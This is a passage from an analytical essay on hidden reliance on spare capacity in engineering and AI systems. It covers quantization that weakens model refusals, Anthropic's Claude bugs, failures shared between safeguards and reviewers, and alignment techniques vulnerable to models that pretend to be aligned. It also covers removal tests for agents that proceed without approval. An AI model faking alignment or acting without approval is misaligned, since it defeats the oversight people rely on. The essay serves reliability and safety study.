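Quantization also made some answers less biased. On questions where the original models had always or nearly always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it only about 70% of the time. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization disturbs everything the model has learned, good and bad. Bias still increased overall because many more of the original answers had been unbiased than biased.

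Randomness in the models' answers can't explain much of the result. A question counted as newly biased after only one stereotyped answer in five tries, so retesting even the unchanged model would probably turn up a few. But at 8 bits, where the model is almost identical to the original, fewer than 1% of the questions met this criterion.

### Refusals that weaken while quality holds

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether we can assume that a quantized model that still writes well also refuses as well as before. Kadadekar covered 51 combinations of six models and several quantization methods, with six of the combinations serving as baselines, and measured quality mainly by how closely the model's text matched reference answers.

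In nine of the combinations, quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the baseline, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a model with about a billion weights scored eight points higher on text quality than its baseline but refused harmful requests 68 points less often. A team that tested quality first and checked safety only if something looked wrong would have approved all nine.

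Seven of the nine cases came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which account for 11 of the combinations. The other two came from a third family of methods, at its 2-bit and 3-bit settings. At 4 bits and above, this family changed refusals by less than three points, as scored by the main judge. The number of bits therefore doesn't determine whether a model keeps refusing, because results varied widely among 4-bit methods.

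Quality was also a poor predictor of safety in general. Kadadekar compared every quality measure with every safety measure, and in each of the 36 pairs, the two rose together in some models, while in others one rose as the other fell. Looking inside the models didn't help much either, because neurons associated with safety had about 1.4 times as much rounding error as the others whether or not the model's refusals had weakened.

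The largest models in the study have about 7 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. Software measured text quality and counted refusals by their wording, and an AI judge counted refusals separately, but no people scored the answers. The largest change in refusals was 68 points when counted by wording and 57 when counted by the judge. A second AI judge agreed with the first on about 90% of a large sample and changed none of the nine cases. Kadadekar worked alone. Other models would probably give different percentages.

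Other evidence is just as mixed. Rath and Maliakkal cite research in which moderate compression left a model's biases largely unchanged, and other research in which it worsened the treatment of some groups. Pruning sometimes makes a model produce less toxic text, probably because its writing gets worse in general, while also making it less accurate about small minorities. These studies suggest that some of the precision that looks like slack on a quality test protects other behavior, but how much depends on the model and the method, and sometimes compression causes no loss.

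### A workaround that hid a second fault

Companies that run models at large scale also change the software around them, and faults there can be hard to notice. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in such software. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. These reports cover only errors that someone noticed.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs. One of them involved the step in which the software picks the next token. It first finds the most likely candidates, and on some of Anthropic's hardware an exact search was slow, because the model was spread across many chips. Engineers had therefore used a faster, approximate search, which could make mistakes among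 the unlikely candidates. The trouble developed as follows:

1. In December 2024, the software occasionally lost the most likely token, and engineers added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they rewrote this part of the software. They believed they had fixed the cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, so they removed the workaround.
3. The approximate search had a second fault, which sometimes made it return completely wrong candidates. The workaround had been hiding this fault, and without it the errors reached users.

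InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact search, which had become fast enough by then.

This is close to the Therac-25 case, in which hardware interlocks hid a software error until the manufacturer left them out. The approximate search relied on the workaround for redundancy, but nobody had recorded this, so the engineers were free to remove it. Anthropic's regular tests didn't detect the loss, and one reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The engineers removed the workaround because they thought a repair had made it unnecessary, not to save money. The cost saving came from the earlier choice of an approximate search.

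The other two bugs were simpler. In one, a faulty performance setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the other, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic says that all three problems were accidents and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

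### Three changes to Claude Code

Six months later, users complained again, now about Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and some related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) again found three causes, but this time all three began as attempts to make the product faster or its answers shorter.

| Change | In effect | Intended benefit | Source of the harm |
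|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | The trade-off itself |
| Clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Less text | A cost that the first tests missed |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic made medium the default because some users had found the high setting so slow that the program appeared to freeze. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it told users about the change. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision after users complained. The company had misjudged how much users cared about the loss in quality, but it had measured that loss beforehand, so this was a deliberate trade-off and not silent reliance.

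The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the temporary copy that makes follow-up requests cheap had expired, so sending less text would save time and money. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work but no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made the sessions more expensive, because the constant deletions kept the software from reusing its temporary copies. Nobody had weighed this unintended loss, and the bug passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle.

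Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 could do without older reasoning on a research task, which seems to conflict with the complaints. But the researchers kept the reasoning from the last ten turns, while the bug left only the most recent block. The model may have needed some of its earlier reasoning but not all of it. If so, the last ten turns included the slack it relied on, and the older reasoning was unnecessary.

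Of these changes, the length limit is the closest to a case of silent reliance. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After the release, engineers removed the lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The model evidently needed some of the words that had looked like waste to do its work well. Anthropic withdrew the limit four days after introducing it, and now plans gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

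## Safeguards and human reviewers that count on one another

The bug that kept deleting Claude Code's old reasoning got past both code reviews and automated tests. Companies use several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. People can use up this redundancy much as they use up spare servers. When the owners of a check know that two more follow it, they have a reason to make theirs faster or cheaper, and usually nothing bad happens when they do.

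### Three checks

Suppose a company puts every software change through an automated test, a human review and a trial on a few users, and each check misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

The company accepts up to 0.25% of faults getting past all three checks. The review team would like to work faster, and calculates that if it missed 20% of faults, only 0.2% would get past all three. This is correct as long as the other two teams change nothing. But they can make the same calculation, and if every team relaxes to 20%, 0.8% of faults get through. As with shared float in a project schedule, the slack each team saw was real, but only enough for one of them.

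The calculation also assumes that the checks miss different faults. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, all three teams might work from the same mistaken description of what the program should do, and none of them would recognize the fault. If a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause like this, 1% of all faults pass every check because of it. Independent misses add less than 0.1%, so about 1.1% of faults get through even though no team has become less careful.

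| Misses per check | Shared misses | Faults that pass all three, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 100 |
| 20% | none | 800 |
| 10% | a tenth | about 1,070 |
| 20% | a tenth | about 2,610 |

A team that measures only its own misses sees a 10% miss rate whether or not other checks share those misses. Adding a fourth check of the same quality would cut the total miss rate from 0.1% to 0.01% if all misses were independent, but only from 1.07% to 1.01% if the new check had the same blind spot as the others. In that case, halving the shared misses would help far more, bringing the total down to about 0.6%.

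### Adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. One of his reasons is that a backup can introduce a new common cause of failure. In an example that Institutional Investor retells, extra engines make an aircraft less likely to lose all its power, but each one could also explode and bring the aircraft down. Another reason is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect a colleague to act. Sagan also thought that people who feel well protected may take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

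He illustrated shirking with a model in which a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on how the loss is calculated. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, security still declines after the fifth guard, but only gradually, to about 70% with 15 guards. The table shows both versions and a milder one that Bunn also considered.

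| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn pointed out that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are. More colleagues can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might have stayed to fight. Bunn suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks, though guards are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

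He nevertheless accepted Sagan's main point that guards aren't like spare parts, and he raised further problems. A site that needs more guards quickly may make its existing guards work longer hours, or hire new ones with less training and fewer background checks. Interviews at some American plants suggested that this was already happening. Sagan had given a warning but had not recommended against adding guards.

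In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) worked out when shirking cancels the benefit of an extra checker. In the model, each team member chooses a miss rate. A lower rate takes more effort, and everyone suffers the same penalty if a fault gets past the whole team. As the team grows, each member's effort matters less, so each chooses a higher miss rate.

Suppose that halving a person's miss rate always takes the same extra effort, and that one person working alone would choose to miss 1% of faults. Under Cheng's equations, two people who share the work equally will each miss 10%, and three will each miss about 22%. However many people join, the team still misses 1% and puts in the same total effort as one person working alone.

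If each further reduction in the miss rate takes much more effort than the last, people relax only a little when checkers are added, and the extra checkers help. If it takes only slightly more effort, people relax so much that a bigger team misses more. Cheng had no data on which case is more common. The model also assumes that members know about each other and choose their own effort, which is true of reviewers but not of an automated test. A test becomes less strict only if somebody changes it, for example by raising the alarm threshold after people complain about false alarms.

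In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's mechanisms in a simple security system. The results supported two of them, common-cause errors and shirking, but not overcompensation. Since the simulation used Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent with one another rather than whether real guards behave this way.

### Alignment techniques that may fail together

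AI developers also expect layers of protection to make up for one another's weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this expectation is justified for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as people want. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases.

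Dung and Mai listed seven general conditions that might defeat a technique and judged which techniques each would affect.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
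| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for AI systems, then trains a new system on the results | 2 |

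The first three techniques in the table are all vulnerable to five conditions, including a sudden jump in a model's abilities, a model that learns early on to pretend to be aligned, and tasks for which judging an answer is no easier than producing it. These techniques are also the cheapest to add to companies' standard training process, and Dung and Mai think they fail together largely because they all depend on that process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification, the techniques whose weaknesses differ most, are expensive or make the system less capable. A developer who chooses safeguards by cost could therefore end up with several layers but little redundancy.

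Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, which is that a model may learn the wrong lesson from its alignment training. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice in a leading model.

The ratings are the judgment of two researchers, who call them exploratory and uncertain. The ratings are also not always consistent. In discussing iterated amplification, the researchers mention deception and collusion between AI systems as possible weaknesses, but their table marks the technique as safe from both. They also deliberately chose the conditions most likely to affect many techniques and left out the weaknesses peculiar to each, so counting shared conditions will tend to exaggerate the overlap.

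Techniques that share a weakness also don't necessarily fail in the same cases. A sudden jump in ability could defeat two techniques, for example, but each might fail at a different level of ability. The ratings don't include the probabilities needed to calculate how often both would fail. Dung and Mai considered only ways of training or designing a system, and left out monitoring and testing, which may fail for quite different reasons. Their analysis is most useful as a list of questions to ask before counting two techniques as two layers.

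### Attention as spare capacity

A human reviewer is often the last safeguard, and the reviewer's attention is a form of spare capacity. A reviewer with four hours a day and 24 changes to review has ten minutes for each. If the number of changes doubles, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each, leave half waiting, or get help. Reading faster may raise the miss rate even though nobody has changed the review rules. The team sending the changes will see only that it has become more productive.

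Even a mediocre AI checker can help a human reviewer if its errors differ from the person's. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a researcher who notices 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 6%. For a tired researcher who notices 50%, the assistant cuts misses from 50% to 15%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the benefit depends on people continuing to look for hazards themselves.

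If the same researcher comes to rely on the assistant completely, they will miss the 30% of hazards that it misses, up from the 20% they missed alone. To do better with the assistant than alone, the researcher must still notice more than a third of the hazards it misses. Radpour considers uncritical trust the most dangerous case, because the person's errors then match the machine's. An organization that adds an AI checker while giving its reviewers less time may lose the protection the checker added.

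### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. They also sent so many requests at once that the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

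The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, which just over 800 Waymo cars entered between noon and 11 p.m. The count covers stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The cars coped well at first, but in the evening their requests overwhelmed the staff. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

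In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. It described their advice as a "helpful safety redundancy", since a car may ask for it even when it could confidently go on alone. Requests per mile had fallen as the software improved, and Waymo expected to adjust staffing to match. A small pool of staff can be enough only while the cars need help at different times, but the power cut left hundreds of cars with the same question on the same evening.

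In a rough example with invented numbers, 70 people who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute, while 800 cars that each ask once every five minutes send 160. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes over eight minutes to reach a person. As in any queue, waits get long even before the staff are fully busy. Soon after the event, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could make such delays spiral. Pictures showed stalled robotaxis blocking one another, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first.

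The city's emergency staff were the other backup, and the surge also made it harder for them to reach Waymo. They made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo was relying on the city's spare capacity when the city needed it to deal with the power cut.

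This case is only partly an example of silent reliance. Waymo knew that its cars sent requests for help and tracked how often they did, and the company says the arrangement had worked in smaller outages. No one seems to have noticed how many requests would arrive in a large one. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, but by December 2025 they were causing part of the danger.

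Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional power cut so that they don't have to ask remote staff at every dark traffic light. This reduces the staff's workload by removing a check. Whether it is safe depends on how often the staff would have corrected the cars, which outsiders can't judge. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to reveal how often remote staff step in. In its letter, Waymo says only that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

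Human reviewers can also be wrong. The Senate report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. The car was supposed to reject unsafe advice, so each safeguard should have caught the other's mistake.

### More code for the same reviewers

Software companies face a slower version of the same problem when AI writes more code than people used to. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites an October 2026 securities filing, which says Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions that September. It also says each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If an engineer spent one hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading the same share at the same speed would now take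 over 45 hours a day.

Anthropic's engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing work, but that can't make up for a factor of 45. The company must be reading some code faster, checking it with other tools, or not having a person read it at all. None of these is necessarily unsafe, since much code may not need a careful human reading and an AI reviewer doesn't get tired. But if similar models write the code, the tests and the review, a misunderstanding they share could go undetected. The filing reports the amount of code but not how many faults get through.

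Broader evidence comes from the annual survey of software professionals by DORA, a Google research programme. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% drop in delivery stability (how rarely releases go wrong and need fixing) and a 1.5% drop in throughput (how quickly teams deliver changes). In 2025, teams that used more AI delivered faster, but their releases were still less stable.

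We would expect this pattern if teams were producing code faster than they could check it. However, these are only correlations, from surveys that rely on what people report about their own work. Teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI sooner and release less stable software. Even if AI use does cause the instability, overloaded reviewers are only one possible reason.

### The second radiologist

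A Swedish breast-screening trial is the best counterexample, because it removed a human check from most cases without making the results worse. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard method or to one with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

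The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. As Springer Medicine explains, one radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. About 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group.

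| Final result | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, matter most here because they include the ones that the readers missed. Without counting them, nobody could have known whether the extra cancers found at screening were the dangerous ones, because screening can detect cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Finding these raises the detection rate without preventing any interval cancers.

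There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer per woman, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so fairly narrowly, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This is strong evidence that the new method isn't much worse at preventing interval cancers, and weaker evidence that it is better.

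The trial replaced the second radiologist with software for most women and kept both radiologists for those at highest risk. This moved a scarce resource to where it was most useful, as Google's Autopilot does with memory. The software may also have detected different features from the radiologist, in which case the pair would have kept some of the benefit of independent errors. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

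Several things made it possible to test removing the second reading in breast screening. The second reading had a clear job, so the researchers knew what might get worse without it. They ran the old method alongside the new one and assigned women to each at random. They also set a minimum detection rate in advance, because they thought detection might decline. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the AI group had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women in the early analysis.

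Above all, a missed cancer is usually discovered later. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the researchers waited until every participant had completed two years of follow-up before assessing the misses. Interval cancers were common enough to count in a trial of this size. But a software company that stops using a second reviewer may never learn which faults that person would have found, and a two-year study would probably miss a failure that happens once in a decade.

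Even this trial couldn't measure every risk of the change. If a faulty update made the software give low scores to dangerous mammograms, the software could both send many of them to a single reader and leave the suspicious areas unmarked. Two radiologists working without the software wouldn't share this cause of failure. Ordinary screening results might not reveal the fault until the interval cancers appeared.

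## How AI developers can detect reliance on slack

The Swedish researchers learned what the second radiologist contributed by removing that reader for most women in one group and tracking which cancers were later found. Without such a test, a component that relies on another's slack looks the same as one that doesn't while the slack remains. Nobody learned that the reporting service needed the database's spare queries until the database team removed them.

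The most direct way to find reliance is therefore to remove the slack, briefly and reversibly, and see what breaks. Most of the evidence about this method comes from large web companies, which have used it for years.

### Planned outages

Google's Chubby is a lock service, which lets programs on different machines agree on which of them may do a particular job. Its global version failed so rarely that other teams built services that couldn't work without it. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too, and many users noticed.

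Google's engineers responded by making Chubby less reliable. They try to meet an availability target without exceeding it by much. If real failures in a quarter haven't used up the permitted downtime, they shut Chubby down themselves. A target of 99.99%, for example, permits about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days. If real failures have taken 3 of those minutes, the engineers can add an outage of up to 10 minutes. A team that has just built an unsafe dependence on Chubby finds out within months, while it still remembers the code.

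Planned outages also prevent some reliance, because users who see Chubby go down are less likely to assume that it never will. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests gentler versions, such as slowing some requests or designing a service so that it isn't faster when few people are using it. These reveal different problems, because a program that handles a Chubby outage well may still hang when Chubby is slow.

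A test can also do more damage than its designers expect. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked all access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, staff and customers were losing access to key systems. The engineers stopped the test at once, but their attempt to undo the change failed because they had never tested the rollback procedure. They restored access within an hour using another method that they had already tested. They had reviewed the plan thoroughly and expected its effects to be limited, but nobody can be sure of the effects of a test for unknown dependencies beforehand. Google therefore now requires engineers to test rollback procedures before large tests of this kind.

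### Chaos engineering

Netflix engineers named the wider practice chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) defines it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions. Netflix's best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen machines during working hours, and its engineers now design every service to survive the loss of a machine. A monthly exercise called Chaos Kong moves users away from an entire region, as if all its data centres had failed.

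A later Netflix platform runs smaller experiments automatically. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe a typical one:

1. An engineer picks a service that viewers should be able to do without, such as the one that remembers where they stopped watching.
2. The platform randomly assigns 1% of users to a test group and another 1% to a comparison group. Each group gets its own small copy of the servers that call this service.
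3. In the test group, every call to the service returns an error.
4. The platform compares how many videos start successfully in the two groups.

Some of these experiments showed that a service was more important to the business than its owner had intended. Another experiment added 900 milliseconds to the calls that one program made to a second. The first program had a limited number of threads, or workers, for such calls, and soon all of them were waiting. For example, ten workers can make 200 calls a second when each call takes 50 milliseconds, but only about 10 when each takes 950. The program's settings allowed it to wait far longer than a call normally took, but it relied on the second program responding much faster than those settings required. The engineers fixed this by shortening the time a worker could wait for a response.

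To limit the danger, Netflix runs the experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are around to help, and limits their combined effect to 5% of traffic in any region. The platform also stops an experiment early if too many users have trouble. Such precautions are standard advice, and *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) lists containing the impact and starting with simple problems among the main concepts for practitioners.

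The precautions also create blind spots. An experiment on 1% of users puts almost no extra load on shared machines, so it can't show whether there is enough spare capacity for everyone. Testing that requires something like Chaos Kong. The automatic platform also skips any experiment it rates unsafe, which leaves the most fragile dependencies untested. And the effect of a fault in only one brand of television may be too small to see in the total.

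The experiments can also simulate the wrong failure. Netflix once confirmed that its system coped when one service returned errors. In a later incident, none of the service's machines appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure the experiment hadn't covered.

### Why waiting for a failure takes so long

A team could instead cut the slack and wait for complaints. The 90-day trial of 60 servers had a 64% chance of ending without a failure, and a team could use the same calculation to find how long a trial must run to be convincing.

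If something fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To exclude a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a team needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the answer is

n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials needed, with no failures |
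|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 200 days with 95% confidence, a team needs about 600 days of testing without a failure, which is more than a year and a half. A 90-day test without a failure excludes only rates above about 1 in 30. If one failure occurs, which might be bad luck, the team needs about 950 days in all to exclude a rate of 1 in 200.

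The trials must also be independent, and the system mustn't change in the meantime. If a chatbot answers 600 questions in an afternoon, those don't count as 600 independent trials of how it handles a power cut. Netflix's engineers change their system hundreds of times a day, so a result from last year describes a different system.

Creating the rare condition is much quicker than waiting for it to occur. Team A could ask B to move its work to A's machines one morning, and if there are only 10 spare servers where B needs 25, the first attempt will reveal the shortage. If the shortage caused trouble in only one failover out of five, 14 failovers without trouble would rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Team A would still need B's records to estimate how often B's own machines will fail. The test also works only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

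A Google outage shows how a careful trial can miss a condition. Engineers had tested a new feature thoroughly on a small scale, but not together with a rare configuration keyword. Someone later made a configuration change that used the keyword. The change seemed harmless, so it went through a less strict trial before going out worldwide, and systems across the company began crashing repeatedly.

### Removal tests on AI systems

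AI developers can withdraw slack in the same way, although what they withdraw is often words or precision rather than machines.

| What to withdraw | How to withdraw it | Possible sign of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a prompt | Remove one line at a time | Worse results on a task the line doesn't mention |
| The agent's full history | Compact it much earlier than usual | The agent breaks a rule the user gave at the start |
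| Numerical precision | Run the model with fewer bits | Fewer refusals, although the writing is as good as before |
| A reviewer's quick reply | Hold replies back for an hour | The agent goes ahead without approval |
| A particular model | Swap in another of equal accuracy | A downstream model or user does worse |

Anthropic used the first of these in April 2026, when it found the harm done by a length limit in Claude Code's prompt. Such differences can be hard to tell from chance. If a model gets about 80% of questions right, the difference between its scores on two separate sets of 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points could be due to chance. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing them answer by answer removes much of this noise. A team that tests 20 lines and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each should also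 expect about one false alarm.

Early compaction could have exposed the problem with Summer Yue's email agent even in a small test inbox. But since rules survive better in short histories, compacting after 10,000 tokens makes the loss look smaller than it is. Developers would do better to fill the test history with realistic text up to the usual length, or to force several compactions in a row. The test also needs to tempt the agent to break the rule, for example with an inbox full of obvious junk.

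Developers can roughly estimate a model's margin by lowering its numerical precision one step at a time until its behavior starts to change. The estimate holds only for the quantization method they used.

Developers can delay a reviewer's responses to test whether the software takes a missing response as approval, and whether requests pile up as they did for Waymo's remote staff. They can also add known faults to the reviewer's queue, then halve the review time and count how many more the reviewer misses.

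For the last test, the developer can often get a second model with little extra work by retraining the first from a different random starting point. The new model will have about the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. If a downstream component then gets worse, it depended on something about the old model that the accuracy score didn't measure. The component may have relied on slack, or it may have adapted to the old model's errors, as Pinterest's ranking model had. Either way, the developer has found a dependence that a routine update could break.

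These tests are riskier to run on real users than Netflix's were. A failed experiment at Netflix usually means that somebody can't watch a film, but if a developer weakens refusals for 1% of real users, some may get dangerous help that nobody can take back. Such tests belong on copies of the system, with fake inboxes and planted requests. The drawback is that a copy never reproduces real use completely, which is why Basiri and colleagues preferred to experiment on the live system.

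A developer can also add slack to test whether a cost-saving change is causing a problem. It can build a reference system without the change and run the two side by side. The VeXact engine served as such a reference for rounding differences in reinforcement learning. A company could similarly answer a small sample of requests at full precision, with the whole history in context, and compare the results with its usual answers. Each of these answers is expensive, but only a few are needed. The comparison tests only the suspected cause and won't reveal a fault that both systems share.

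### What to measure

The margin itself is the simplest thing to monitor. For the database, this is the gap between its capacity and its highest load, and for a reviewer it might be the minutes available per change. Cloudflare could have tracked how far its file's feature count was below the limit of 200, although the file grew too suddenly for a trend to give much warning.

Averages are a poor guide to a system's safety margin. Google notes that a system that alternates between 200 requests in one second and none in the next has the same average load as one that receives a steady 100 per second, but needs twice the capacity. In another Google example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, while 5% take 20 times as long. An alarm based on the average would miss large changes in those slow requests over the day. Teams should therefore record the smallest margin in each period as well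 as the usual one.

It matters who can change an alarm's threshold. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, recalls the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, probably to save money. The temperature alarm would then have sounded all the time, so staff raised its threshold and lost any early warning. An alarm protects another component only if its threshold is based on what that component needs. If the team that owns the component being optimized sets the threshold just beyond the current normal level, the threshold will move whenever that team cuts slack.

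More measurements aren't necessarily better. According to Leveson, NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped predict the accident.

A language model's average score can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse, so the developer can keep a fixed set of questions and count how many answers go from right to wrong after every change. It should first run the unchanged model twice to see how many answers vary anyway. It should then sort the new errors by subject and type of user, because 40 errors scattered at random do less damage than 40 errors concentrated in questions about elderly patients.

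In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that an agent's risk can build up over many turns even when each turn looks acceptable, so developers should assess whole interactions, including what the agent stores in memory and uses later. The article is a perspective that draws on other people's research and does not measure how often this happens.

After a local change, the most important measure is usually how the whole system affects its users. Netflix judges its experiments by how many videos start each second, because this is close to what viewers care about. For an email agent, a similar measure is whether it deletes anything without approval. But a good result may only mean that another safeguard held or that the agent was lucky. In the inbox experiment, a developer who counted only deletions would have missed most of the sessions in which the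 summary had lost the user's rule. Netflix also tracks finer measures, such as delays and processor load, and sometimes ends an experiment because of them before viewers notice anything.

### Records of who uses what

Some reliance is visible in records a company already keeps. An access log can list every program that reads a model's output file, including those the model's owner was never told about. The owner can then ask the people who maintain those programs what the programs need from the file.

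Netflix built a tool called Monocle that collects such information for each service by combining performance data with traces that follow requests from one service to the next. It shows how often one service calls another, how long the calls take and whether there is a fallback. Netflix meant the tool to help choose experiments, but it found some faults without running any. In one kind of fault, a program would wait up to four seconds for an answer, while the code around it gave up after one. Both numbers had long been available, but nobody had seen them side by side.

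These records can cover too short a period. Monocle shows the past two weeks, and if B moves its work to A's servers on one day in 200, there is a 7% chance that a two-week record includes such a day. Logs also miss indirect users. If one program copies the file and three others read the copy, the log shows one reader. A log also shows who uses an output but not which property of it they need. It would have listed the car detector as a user of the disparity model without showing that distant objects mattered to the detector. People who rely on a model's advice may not appear in the log at all.

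### Listing the assumptions

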